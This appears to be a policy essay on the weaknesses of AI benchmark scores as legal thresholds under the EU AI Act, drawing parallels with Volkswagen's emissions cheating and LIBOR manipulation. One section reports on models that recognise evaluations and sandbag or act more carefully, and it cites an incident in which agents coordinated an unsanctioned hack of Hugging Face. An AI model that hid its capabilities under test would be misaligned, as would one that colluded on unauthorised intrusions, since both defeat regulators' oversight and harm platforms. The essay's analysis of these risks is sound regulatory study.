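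Very hard tests have the opposite problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Astra scored 3 percent and the others scored zero. At up to $300 per problem, a full run can cost $20,400, about twenty times the limit Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes both problems with one formula. A question's power to distinguish between leading models is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the leading models' ability, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far developers or models can predict the question, for instance through contamination. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match, and falls when a question is too easy or too hard. As models improve, new questions must be harder, and the experts who can write them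 are scarce and expensive. This is a theoretical model, but the two FrontierMath tests behave as it predicts.

A regulator has a slightly easier task than companies competing for first place, because it needs questions that separate models near the legal threshold, which lies some way below the best model. It could therefore keep using a test for a while after the best model had mastered it. Saturation would matter even less if the law set a fixed level of ability. A test of whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack remains useful when every leading model passes, because it still identifies weaker models that fail. Tests become outdated so quickly under the AI Act because the Act's threshold depends on which models are the most advanced.

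Errors in the tests are another problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the threshold were a fixed score, such a correction could put an unchanged model above it. A threshold tied to a reference model's score would be less affected, provided that the regulator retests the reference model.

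The Commission would have to make these revisions much faster than it has acted on the compute threshold, which is still at its original value. A basket would require new decisions twice a year about several tests, a reference model and a set of instructions. The Commission might set the method in a delegated act and leave the choice of tests to an expert group, but it is legally unsettled whether the Act allows it to delegate that much.

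### Adding tests of harmful behaviour

A model's general ability also doesn't fully show how dangerous it is. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model less capable than the most advanced ones can still help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. In this companion to the proposal above, which he co-wrote, he proposes pairing its capability score with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour such as giving dangerous biological advice or manipulating a user.

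In the first stage of his procedure, all general-purpose models would take the inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that exceed the capability threshold, show a warning sign in the quick checks or are meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would then face more demanding safety tests. This saves money but partly undercuts his own argument. A model with mediocre general capabilities but dangerous knowledge of biology could avoid the second stage, because the quick checks don't cover biology.

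Safety tests are less developed than capability tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many target very specific problems, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He considers cybersecurity tests fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage.

Safety tests are also a doubtful way to decide which developers have safety duties. A developer could train its model to refuse the dangerous requests in the test to avoid the stricter tier and its duty to protect the model from theft. Anyone who then stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Testing what a model can do with its refusals switched off would avoid this problem, but such tests are again capability tests, limited to dangerous capabilities. They would also fit the Act better, since Article 51(1)(a) covers only capabilities. A harmful tendency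 could probably trigger the stricter tier only through designation, which allows the Commission to consider a model's "impact" as well as its capabilities.

### Industry's objection

Developers reasonably object that a capability trigger would be hard to predict. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best measure in principle. But it argues that benchmarks saturate and change too often, and lack the common standards needed for legal certainty. The regulator may also change the test before a model is ready for it.

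The submission therefore asks for capability scores to be an "optional alternative" to compute. If the option belonged to the developer, a company could choose whichever measure kept its model out of the stricter tier. Any model with high scores but low compute would then stay out of that tier, even if the Commission wanted to include it.

The same submission shows how much can depend on the rule for combining scores. It discusses a draft of the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the draft, a developer could skip some safety work for a modified version of an approved model if, among other conditions, the new version scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general ability. The industry authors wanted it to be enough for the new version to score no higher in a majority of relevant categories. A new version could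 then become much better at software engineering and still meet the benchmark condition, as long as it hadn't improved in most other categories.

The complaint about legal certainty is strongest when a score automatically settles a model's classification, and weaker when the Commission uses scores as evidence for designating a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. In the second case, officials can compare several tests, discount a faulty one and consider how many people use the model. Developers would still struggle to predict the outcome, but one disputed mathematics question would be much less likely to decide it.

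## How can a score be corrupted?

Developers, the people who write or own the tests, and the models themselves can all distort the test results behind a capability score. When the score triggers legal obligations, an inflated score could impose duties on a developer that the law didn't intend it to have, while a score that is too low could exempt a dangerous model.

### Developers that choose which results to publish

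A developer can improve its published results without cheating on any single test. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

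Each rating depends partly on who happens to vote and what they ask, so the best of several ratings is likely to be too high. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

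LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena also says that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error.

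That last point doesn't refute the argument, because random error makes it worthwhile to test several copies. The copies' ratings had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes would shrink the error, so LMArena's reply is convincing for a leaderboard that keeps collecting them, but less so for a law that classifies a model by its score on a particular date.

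If a high score triggered legal obligations, a developer would choose its lowest result instead of its highest. It could also choose settings that lower the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model with the same standard software scored 62.7 percent at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5 percent at low effort. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every submission permanently. A regulator could similarly require developers to report every run, and could fix the settings in advance.

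A score also depends on which version of the model the developer submits. Arena said in a statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft, 2026).

Reported scores can change even when the reporting is honest. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. In little more than a day, the model's reported rate of made-up answers went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The FrontierMath Tier 4 score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said it had made corrections to give its best estimates, and that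 most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. That explanation would be reasonable for a product launch, but a difference of a few points could change how a model is classified under the law.

### Training data that contains the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, normally raises a capability score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured it in four Chinese base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models reproduced other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the answers. Those questions weren't in the input, so the models had almost certainly seen them in training.

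The researchers repeated this for 20 benchmarks. They then recalculated each model's average score, marking every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average score | Adjusted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

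Baidu's model falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some questions without memorising them. But the researchers counted only complete, exact matches, so they will have missed other leaks.

HumanEval is also part of the Joint Research Centre's example formula, in which raising a model's HumanEval result from 60 to 100 percent adds 0.79 to its combined score. That would lift a model from 0.20 to the illustrative threshold of 0.99, so contamination of one test could put a much weaker model in the stricter tier.

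A developer could defend itself by arguing that its model had only memorised the answers. For Baidu's model, the two averages are almost 17 points apart, and a company near a threshold would prefer the lower one. The regulator would find the developer's argument hard to assess without the training data, which the developer holds. On tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, contamination would help the developer directly by making the model look safer than it is.

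### Tests that mark answers wrongly

The designers of a test can also make its scores too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified, another test in the Joint Research Centre's basket, asks models to fix faults in real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems with it. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description, which pushes scores up. Engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, which can push scores down.

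Many of these flawed tasks lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, for instance because the marking software requires a function name that isn't in the instructions. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the full set of 500, even if all the tasks that OpenAI didn't review are sound. Other tests are too easy to pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation in which AI agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of airline booking tasks.

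The two kinds of error don't reliably cancel out. A model that has memorised the official fixes can pass a flawed task that a more capable but uncontaminated model fails, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores.

### Test owners that depend on a developer

A developer that pays for a test can gain access to its answers, as happened with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back for independent checks. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published this explanation, although OpenAI had already announced that its o3 model scored just over 25 percent on the benchmark.

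Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. In January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

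None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch AI later compared how a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, did on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. In the three easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the first and 55 percent of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch AI had held back the solutions to just 53 problems in the easier tiers. The 10-point difference there therefore has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the check could easily miss a real advantage from having the solutions.

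A benchmark with a held-back set can still produce useful evidence, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise they didn't know about, made between two organisations with a financial relationship.

OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, so any distortion would probably have raised the result. If a high score triggered legal duties, a benchmark owner's dependence on a developer's money would tend to lower the score instead. The owner might choose harder questions or less favourable settings, or take longer to correct an error that kept the score low.

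### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise evaluations. If a model then hides what it can do, which is a form of sandbagging, its capability score falls, and if it behaves more carefully than usual, its safety score rises. Either error could lead a regulator to impose fewer precautions than the model needs.

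A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found, in eight experiments on 37 openly available models, that recognition and behaviour change can diverge substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

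The possibility is still enough to undermine a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A regulator in that position would have no score to compare with a legal threshold.

Models can also underperform when someone tells them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers asked models to aim for particular scores on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform. A legal trigger would therefore be easiest to evade with the most capable models, which are the ones it is meant to cover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers could then release dangerous models with too few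 safeguards.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident, centred on a cybersecurity benchmark, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest precedent for a product that behaves differently under a regulatory test. The company's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*). In the laboratory, the cars met the US limit for nitrogen oxides, pollutants that harm the lungs.

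The first clear evidence came from tests on ordinary roads. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, but admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

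The agency then told carmakers that it would add tests under driving conditions they couldn't predict. The EU had already been preparing road tests with portable instruments and made them binding for new types of car from September 2017. It initially allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

Volkswagen's software lowered the measured pollution, just as sandbagging would lower a capability score. An AI regulator could run the equivalent of a road test by buying ordinary access to a model, testing it without telling the developer, and comparing the results with the official ones.

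The comparison with cars has limits. A car's emissions can be measured on any drive, but ordinary use of a model rarely reveals whether it could help someone build a weapon. A regulator would have to ask dangerous questions, which the model might recognise as a test. Volkswagen's engineers also designed their software deliberately, whereas Gasser and colleagues point out that a model can adapt to test conditions without anyone directing it to. A regulator might then find that a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use, even though no one intended it to.

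### Do measures fail once they become targets?

Gasser and colleagues argue that scores can be corrupted even without fraud. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less informative once people start aiming for it. For example, schools judged by exam results teach to the test. In most fields, someone has to work out how to game the measure and then do it. But Gasser and colleagues argue that in AI, evaluation results feed directly back into the process that shapes the model, so the model can adapt without any person understanding the test. They conclude that every benchmark eventually loses its value under enough competitive pressure, and that designing a better one only delays this.

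Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to Chatbot Arena itself. The experiment still shows that a model can improve sharply on one measure without a similar improvement elsewhere.

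The best reply is that regulators can interrupt the feedback. For feedback to corrupt a score, a developer has to learn something about the test and train on it, and that training has to raise the score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. Keeping the questions secret makes the test harder to learn about, and replacing them regularly makes old knowledge less useful. Varying the tasks exposes models that have learned particular answers.

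Some evidence supports this reply. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' results on 89 programming tasks with their results on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the drop may reflect harder tasks, but the alterations probably removed some of the benefit of familiarity. Both models kept most of their scores, so the original results were still somewhat informative. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) also tested three leading models and found much less evidence of memorisation on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks.

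These defences can fail. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination. Hidden material can also leak. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent grading rules that weren't in its instructions, while an earlier version did so on only one. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a piece of music, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden marking tests.

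Gasser and colleagues accept that better tests are necessary, but they want regulators to check continually whether scores still match what happens in real use. Each evaluation framework would expire unless someone revalidated it. They also oppose combining several tests into one score, because an improvement in one area can hide a decline in another. That is a serious objection to using the Joint Research Centre's combined score as an automatic trigger, but a weaker objection to using it alongside the separate results.

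The claim that tests inevitably lose their value is stronger than the evidence supports, since nobody has shown that this must happen to a well-kept secret test that is replaced often enough. But secrecy and frequent replacement protect legal triggers less well than leaderboards, because a developer that learns its model scored just above the threshold can weaken the model in that area and submit it again.

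Whether this is cheating depends on what the company sells. If customers get the weakened model, and nobody can easily restore the lost ability, the law has arguably made the product safer. If the company weakens only the copy it sends to the regulator, it is doing what Volkswagen did. A regulator can tell the difference only if it can confirm that the model it tested is the one on the market.

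## What went wrong with LIBOR?

Developers produce most of the figures that decide whether AI laws apply to them, and financial markets relied on a similar arrangement for decades. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark that a trade association compiled each working day from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. In 2012, contracts worth well over $300 trillion used it, according to the Wheatley Review, a UK government inquiry cited in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025).

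A company might borrow at LIBOR plus 2 percent. Banks also used LIBOR in derivatives such as interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed interest rate on an agreed sum and the other pays LIBOR on the same sum. The two sides never exchange the sum itself, so it can be very large, and a tiny change in LIBOR can be worth millions of dollars.

### How banks set the rate

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), which represented banks operating in London, administered LIBOR. It published rates for ten currencies and 15 borrowing periods, from overnight to a year. It chose a panel of banks for each currency, with 16 banks each for the dollar, the pound and the yen. Shortly after 11 a.m., someone at each bank submitted the rate at which the bank "could borrow funds" if it asked other banks for offers "in reasonable market size" and accepted one.

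The question was hypothetical, so a bank could answer it without having borrowed that day. The BBA deliberately left "reasonable market size" undefined, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Connolly* (2022). When a submitter had no offers to go by, they relied on recent loans, prices in related markets or brokers' predictions. The contributing banks oversaw the process through a committee, and they also traded derivatives whose value depended on the result.

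The BBA's agent, Thomson Reuters, ranked the 16 submissions, dropped the highest four and the lowest four, and averaged the other eight. If the banks submitted rates from 2.46 to 2.61 percent in steps of 0.01, the middle eight would run from 2.50 to 2.57 percent and average 2.535 percent.

Suppose the bank that submitted 2.50 submits 3.00 instead. Its figure is now one of the highest four, so the calculation excludes it. But this pushes 2.58 out of the highest four and into the middle group, which raises the average to 2.545 percent. If the bank is due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on $100 billion, it receives an extra $2.5 million.

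Trimming limits the damage, since a plain average of all 16 figures would have risen about three times as much. But it doesn't prevent manipulation, and the bank doesn't need to submit a suspicious number, because 2.58 would have had the same effect as 3.00. Banks that work together can move the rate further. In this table, the bank at 2.50 and those just above it submit 3.00.

| Banks that submit 3.00% | Published rate | Gain on $100 billion over three months |
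| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.535% | None |
| One | 2.545% | $2.5 million |
| Two | 2.555% | $5 million |
| Four | 2.575% | $10 million |
| Five | 2.6325% | $24.4 million |

The jump at five banks occurs because the trimming rule drops only the four highest figures, so one of the false ones enters the average.

Real manipulation was usually much smaller. In November 2005, Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the bank's London office that he would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate. His traders were due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The submitter had planned to submit 4.29 percent but submitted 4.295. The other seven banks in the middle group had all submitted 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063 percent instead of 4.29. On $15 billion for one month, the difference is worth roughly $7,800.

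### Two reasons to misreport

Connolly's request was meant to increase trading profit. A trader might want LIBOR higher one day and lower the next, depending on which contracts were about to pay out. Deutsche Bank's submitters typically moved their figure by half a basis point (0.005 percentage points), which an outsider who saw only the submitted rate could not detect. One submitter testified that they kept the change small so that it wouldn't be obvious.

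The other motive was to look creditworthy. Each bank's submission was public, and during the 2008 financial crisis a high figure suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it. Some banks therefore understated their borrowing costs, a practice traders called "lowballing". Trimming does little to correct this, because all the banks have a reason to misreport in the same direction. If all 16 banks in the example had understated their costs by 0.20 points, the published rate would have fallen by the same amount.

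Lowballing was also easier to notice because outsiders could compare a bank's submissions with other signs of its health. In the spring of 2008, the Wall Street Journal compared submissions with the price of insurance against a bank's default and reported that some banks seemed to be understating their borrowing costs. *The Political Economy of LIBOR's Demise* (Medlin, 2025) cites these reports as early evidence of the problem.

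### Warnings and fines

The BBA responded with a review. Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent the Bank of England a list of proposed reforms, but the BBA adopted almost none of them. It announced minimal changes in November 2008, and British and American regulators, busy with the financial crisis, appeared to accept them.

Statistical evidence was mixed at first. A 2008 paper by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found some odd individual submissions but no sign that anyone had effectively manipulated LIBOR's overall level. In 2010, Connan Snider and Thomas Youle found that submissions tended to bunch near the point where the trimming began. A bank that wants to move the average has reason to aim for that point, because a more extreme submission moves the average no further, just as 3.00 had no more effect than 2.58 in the example. There is no particular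 reason to aim there if the bank only wants to look healthy.

Authorities began fining banks once investigators could read their internal messages. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $453 million to American and British authorities, who found that its traders had routinely asked submitters to adjust their figures and that the bank had deliberately submitted low figures during the financial crisis. Barclays' chairman, chief executive and chief operating officer resigned. In December 2012, UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. The UK regulator had found more than 2,000 written requests for improper submissions at UBS, and at least 45 people who took part in the practice or knew about it.

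The Wheatley Review, published between those two settlements, blamed the design of LIBOR as well as the people who manipulated it. The banks that contributed estimates had a financial interest in the result, and often based their estimates on few real loans. The BBA was supposed to police the same banks it represented. Setting LIBOR was not a regulated activity, so the authorities had weak powers to punish abuse.

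The review recommended keeping LIBOR but moving it to a new administrator under official supervision. Banks would have to back their submissions with real transactions, and rates for thinly traded currencies and periods would end. The review also proposed delaying publication of each bank's figures by three months. The delay weakens banks' motive to understate their borrowing costs, but it also keeps current figures from the journalists and economists who had warned about the problem.

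### Why the American convictions failed

In 2018 a jury convicted Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black, of fraud. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the convictions in January 2022 and ordered acquittals, because prosecutors hadn't proved that the submissions were false.

The prosecution argued that on any day there was one true rate for each borrowing period. It said Deutsche Bank's spreadsheet, the "pricer", produced this rate automatically, so any departure from it at a trader's request was a lie. The prosecution's own witnesses undermined this account. The submitters said they adjusted the pricer by hand every day, whether or not a trader had asked for anything. The main submitter also consulted five brokers, and sometimes followed them instead of the spreadsheet.

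The bank also had no single true borrowing rate. It could borrow $500 million at one rate and $1 billion at another, and the BBA's instructions didn't say which to report. The court concluded that the submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at the rate it submitted, whatever its motive. No witness testified that the bank could not have borrowed at that rate.

This was hard to prove even where the evidence looked damning. On 12 August 2007, Connolly asked for the lowest possible one-month rate over the next few days. The next day, Deutsche Bank's submission was five basis points below any other bank's. But it had submitted the same rate, 5.55 percent, on the previous working day, for which there was no evidence of a request. On 15 August it submitted 5.53 percent, although its submitter had predicted that LIBOR would be about 5.57. But all 16 banks submitted lower rates on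 the 15th than on the 13th, and the submitter's prediction was of the published average, which can differ from one bank's own borrowing cost.

Prosecutors also argued that each submission implied no trader had influenced it. The court rejected this because the BBA had told banks in its instructions not to look at one another's figures but hadn't mentioned their own traders. It said the conduct may have violated "any reasonable notion of fairness", but the wire fraud law required deception.

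*Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions* (Savarese, Anders and colleagues) points out that the US Department of Justice had already used its theory of liability to obtain billions of dollars in penalties from banks. The banks settled, so no court tested the theory until individuals with more to lose challenged it.

### Why the UK Supreme Court quashed Tom Hayes's conviction

Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. In 2015 he became the first person convicted by a jury in the UK over LIBOR, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. Hayes admitted he had pressed submitters to choose figures that helped his trades. He argued that he had asked only for figures within the range of reasonable answers, and had never tried to make anyone submit a rate they didn't believe.

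The trial judge told jurors that the law treated a submission as dishonest whenever trading advantage had played any part in it. Hayes admitted seeking such an advantage, so the jury had almost nothing left to decide about whether the submissions were false.

In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this was wrong. A submission was a statement of opinion, so it was false only if the submitter didn't hold that opinion, which was a question of fact for the jury. The jury could treat the trading motive as evidence that the opinion wasn't genuine, but the judge could not order it to. The court also quashed the conviction of Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro.

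The court did not find that Hayes had behaved honestly. It said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted both men. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted them, decided against a retrial, partly because the men had already served their sentences.

The Serious Fraud Office's investigation had led to nine convictions, according to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025, since updated). On 7 October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed five more of them, all jury verdicts. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) explains that it found nothing to distinguish these cases from the first two.

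Two days later, the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. He argued that he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*). The court said it would give its reasons later. Of the nine convictions, only Peter Johnson's remained. He had also pleaded guilty, and the Serious Fraud Office said in August 2025 that it considered his conviction safe.

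### Proving that an estimate is false

The American and UK courts applied different tests. Suppose a bank could reasonably report anything from 2.50 to 2.54 percent. Its submitter would normally choose 2.51, but he submits 2.54 because a trader asked for a high figure. Under the American test, prosecutors would have to show that the bank could not have borrowed at 2.54, and they would fail. In the UK, a jury would have to decide whether the submitter really thought the bank could borrow at 2.54. If he did, the submission was honest, even though he chose it to please the trader. A submission of 3.00 would be much easier to prosecute in either country, but a careful manipulator can avoid that risk by staying within the range the bank could reasonably report.

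Clearer rules help more than trying to establish a bank's true borrowing cost. In 2013 a new code of conduct for contributing banks barred traders from contacting submitters to influence their figures. A regulator can prove a breach of such a rule with a single email, without knowing the bank's true borrowing cost. Section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012 also created a specific offence of making a false or misleading statement while setting a financial benchmark. Recklessness is enough, and prosecutors don't have to prove a conspiracy. But they must still show that the statement was false or misleading, so an estimate within a reasonable range remains difficult to prosecute.

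The European Commission's guidelines on training compute give developers similar discretion by letting them choose their counting method. Suppose the architecture method puts a model below the threshold and the hardware method puts it above. A manager emails, "Use the one below the threshold," and the company reports the lower figure. The email shows why the company chose that figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong, because the company honestly applied a permitted method.

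This is an inference from fraud cases, and neither ruling governs the AI Act. The Commission also has an easier task than a criminal prosecutor, because Article 101 of the Act lets it fine a developer that negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information. It could still struggle to show that the figure was incorrect or misleading. It could avoid much of this argument by prescribing one method, or by requiring both figures, as Erben and colleagues recommend. It could also require the staff who do the count to record any request to change it.

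Capability scores raise the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum and low effort, and both scores are true results. A developer that reported only the lower score to a regulator would be choosing from a range, much as LIBOR submitters did. If the regulator had specified the effort level beforehand, reporting a run at a different level would clearly breach the rule.

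### What replaced LIBOR

Reform kept LIBOR going for about another decade, but it couldn't create the loans between banks that LIBOR was supposed to measure. Regulators eventually moved contracts to rates based on actual transactions, a change that was effectively completed on 30 June 2023, according to Medlin. The last LIBOR rates ended in 2024, while EURIBOR continues, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025).

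The main dollar replacement is SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The Bank of England publishes SONIA for the pound, and the European Central Bank publishes €STR for the euro, both from unsecured overnight borrowing. All three use actual transactions, so nobody has to ask a bank what it could have paid. To move one of these rates, a bank would have to make a large enough volume of real trades at bad prices. SONIA and €STR still drop the highest and lowest quarters, but measure them by volume of lending, so a few small trades at odd rates have little effect.

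Replacing LIBOR had a drawback, because LIBOR reflected the risk that a bank might fail within the next three or six months. An overnight rate reflects much less of that risk, and SOFR, which is based on loans secured by government bonds, reflects almost none. The new rates are more trustworthy partly because they measure something narrower. Regulators face a similar choice between training compute, which leaves records, and capability, which matters more but is harder to measure.

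Manipulation may not be the only reason LIBOR ended. Medlin argues that the United States wanted to stop depending on a dollar rate that a private body in London controlled, and that American penalties fell disproportionately on European banks. If so, the scandal made replacement politically possible, but it doesn't prove that self-reported figures can't be made reliable. EURIBOR is another reason to be cautious about that conclusion, since its administrator kept the rate and reformed it to use transactions where possible.

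### How far the comparison with AI holds

LIBOR's central weakness was that the banks submitting rates had a stake in the result. AI has the same weakness, since a developer counts its own compute, runs many of its own tests and bears the legal consequences. Its motives may also conflict, as the banks' did. A bank might want a low rate to look healthy and a high one to profit from its trades, while a developer may want high scores to show customers and low ones to show the regulator.

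California's rules partly reproduce the BBA's conflict of interest, because developers write the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks and then test their own models against them. The EU avoids this conflict because the AI Office is not a trade association for developers.

In one respect, AI measurements are more vulnerable to manipulation than LIBOR was. A bank's false submission was one of 16, and its effect was limited because the highest and lowest submissions were discarded and the rest averaged. A developer's compute count isn't averaged with other figures, so if it is false and nobody checks it, it determines whether the law presumes the model to be in the stricter tier. The developer also doesn't need help from rival companies or brokers. In the LIBOR cases, messages involving rival banks and brokers gave investigators much of their evidence.

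The incentive to misreport also differs. LIBOR traders could profit from a change of a thousandth of a percentage point, on any day, in either direction. A developer at 3 × 10²⁵ operations gains nothing by understating its count by 5 percent, while one at 1.04 × 10²⁵ could escape the presumption. Misreported compute figures are therefore likely to be rarer and to cluster just below the threshold. Statisticians could look for that cluster, as Snider and Youle did for LIBOR, but they would have far fewer figures, especially from just below the EU threshold, where developers don't have to report.

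Compute has one large advantage over LIBOR because it concerns something that happened. The chips performed a certain number of operations, and records can narrow down the total. Disputes remain over what to include, but the Commission can settle those by rule. Capability scores have a different advantage, because a regulator can repeat the test years later if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and the software around it. A LIBOR submission can't be checked this way, since nobody can go back to 11 a.m. on 13 August 2007 and ask other banks to lend to Deutsche Bank.

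## What did the EU Benchmarks Regulation change, and would its rules fit AI?

After the LIBOR scandal, regulators wrote rules for the process that produces a financial benchmark, so they could punish misconduct without proving that a particular figure was false. The international standard is the *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators.

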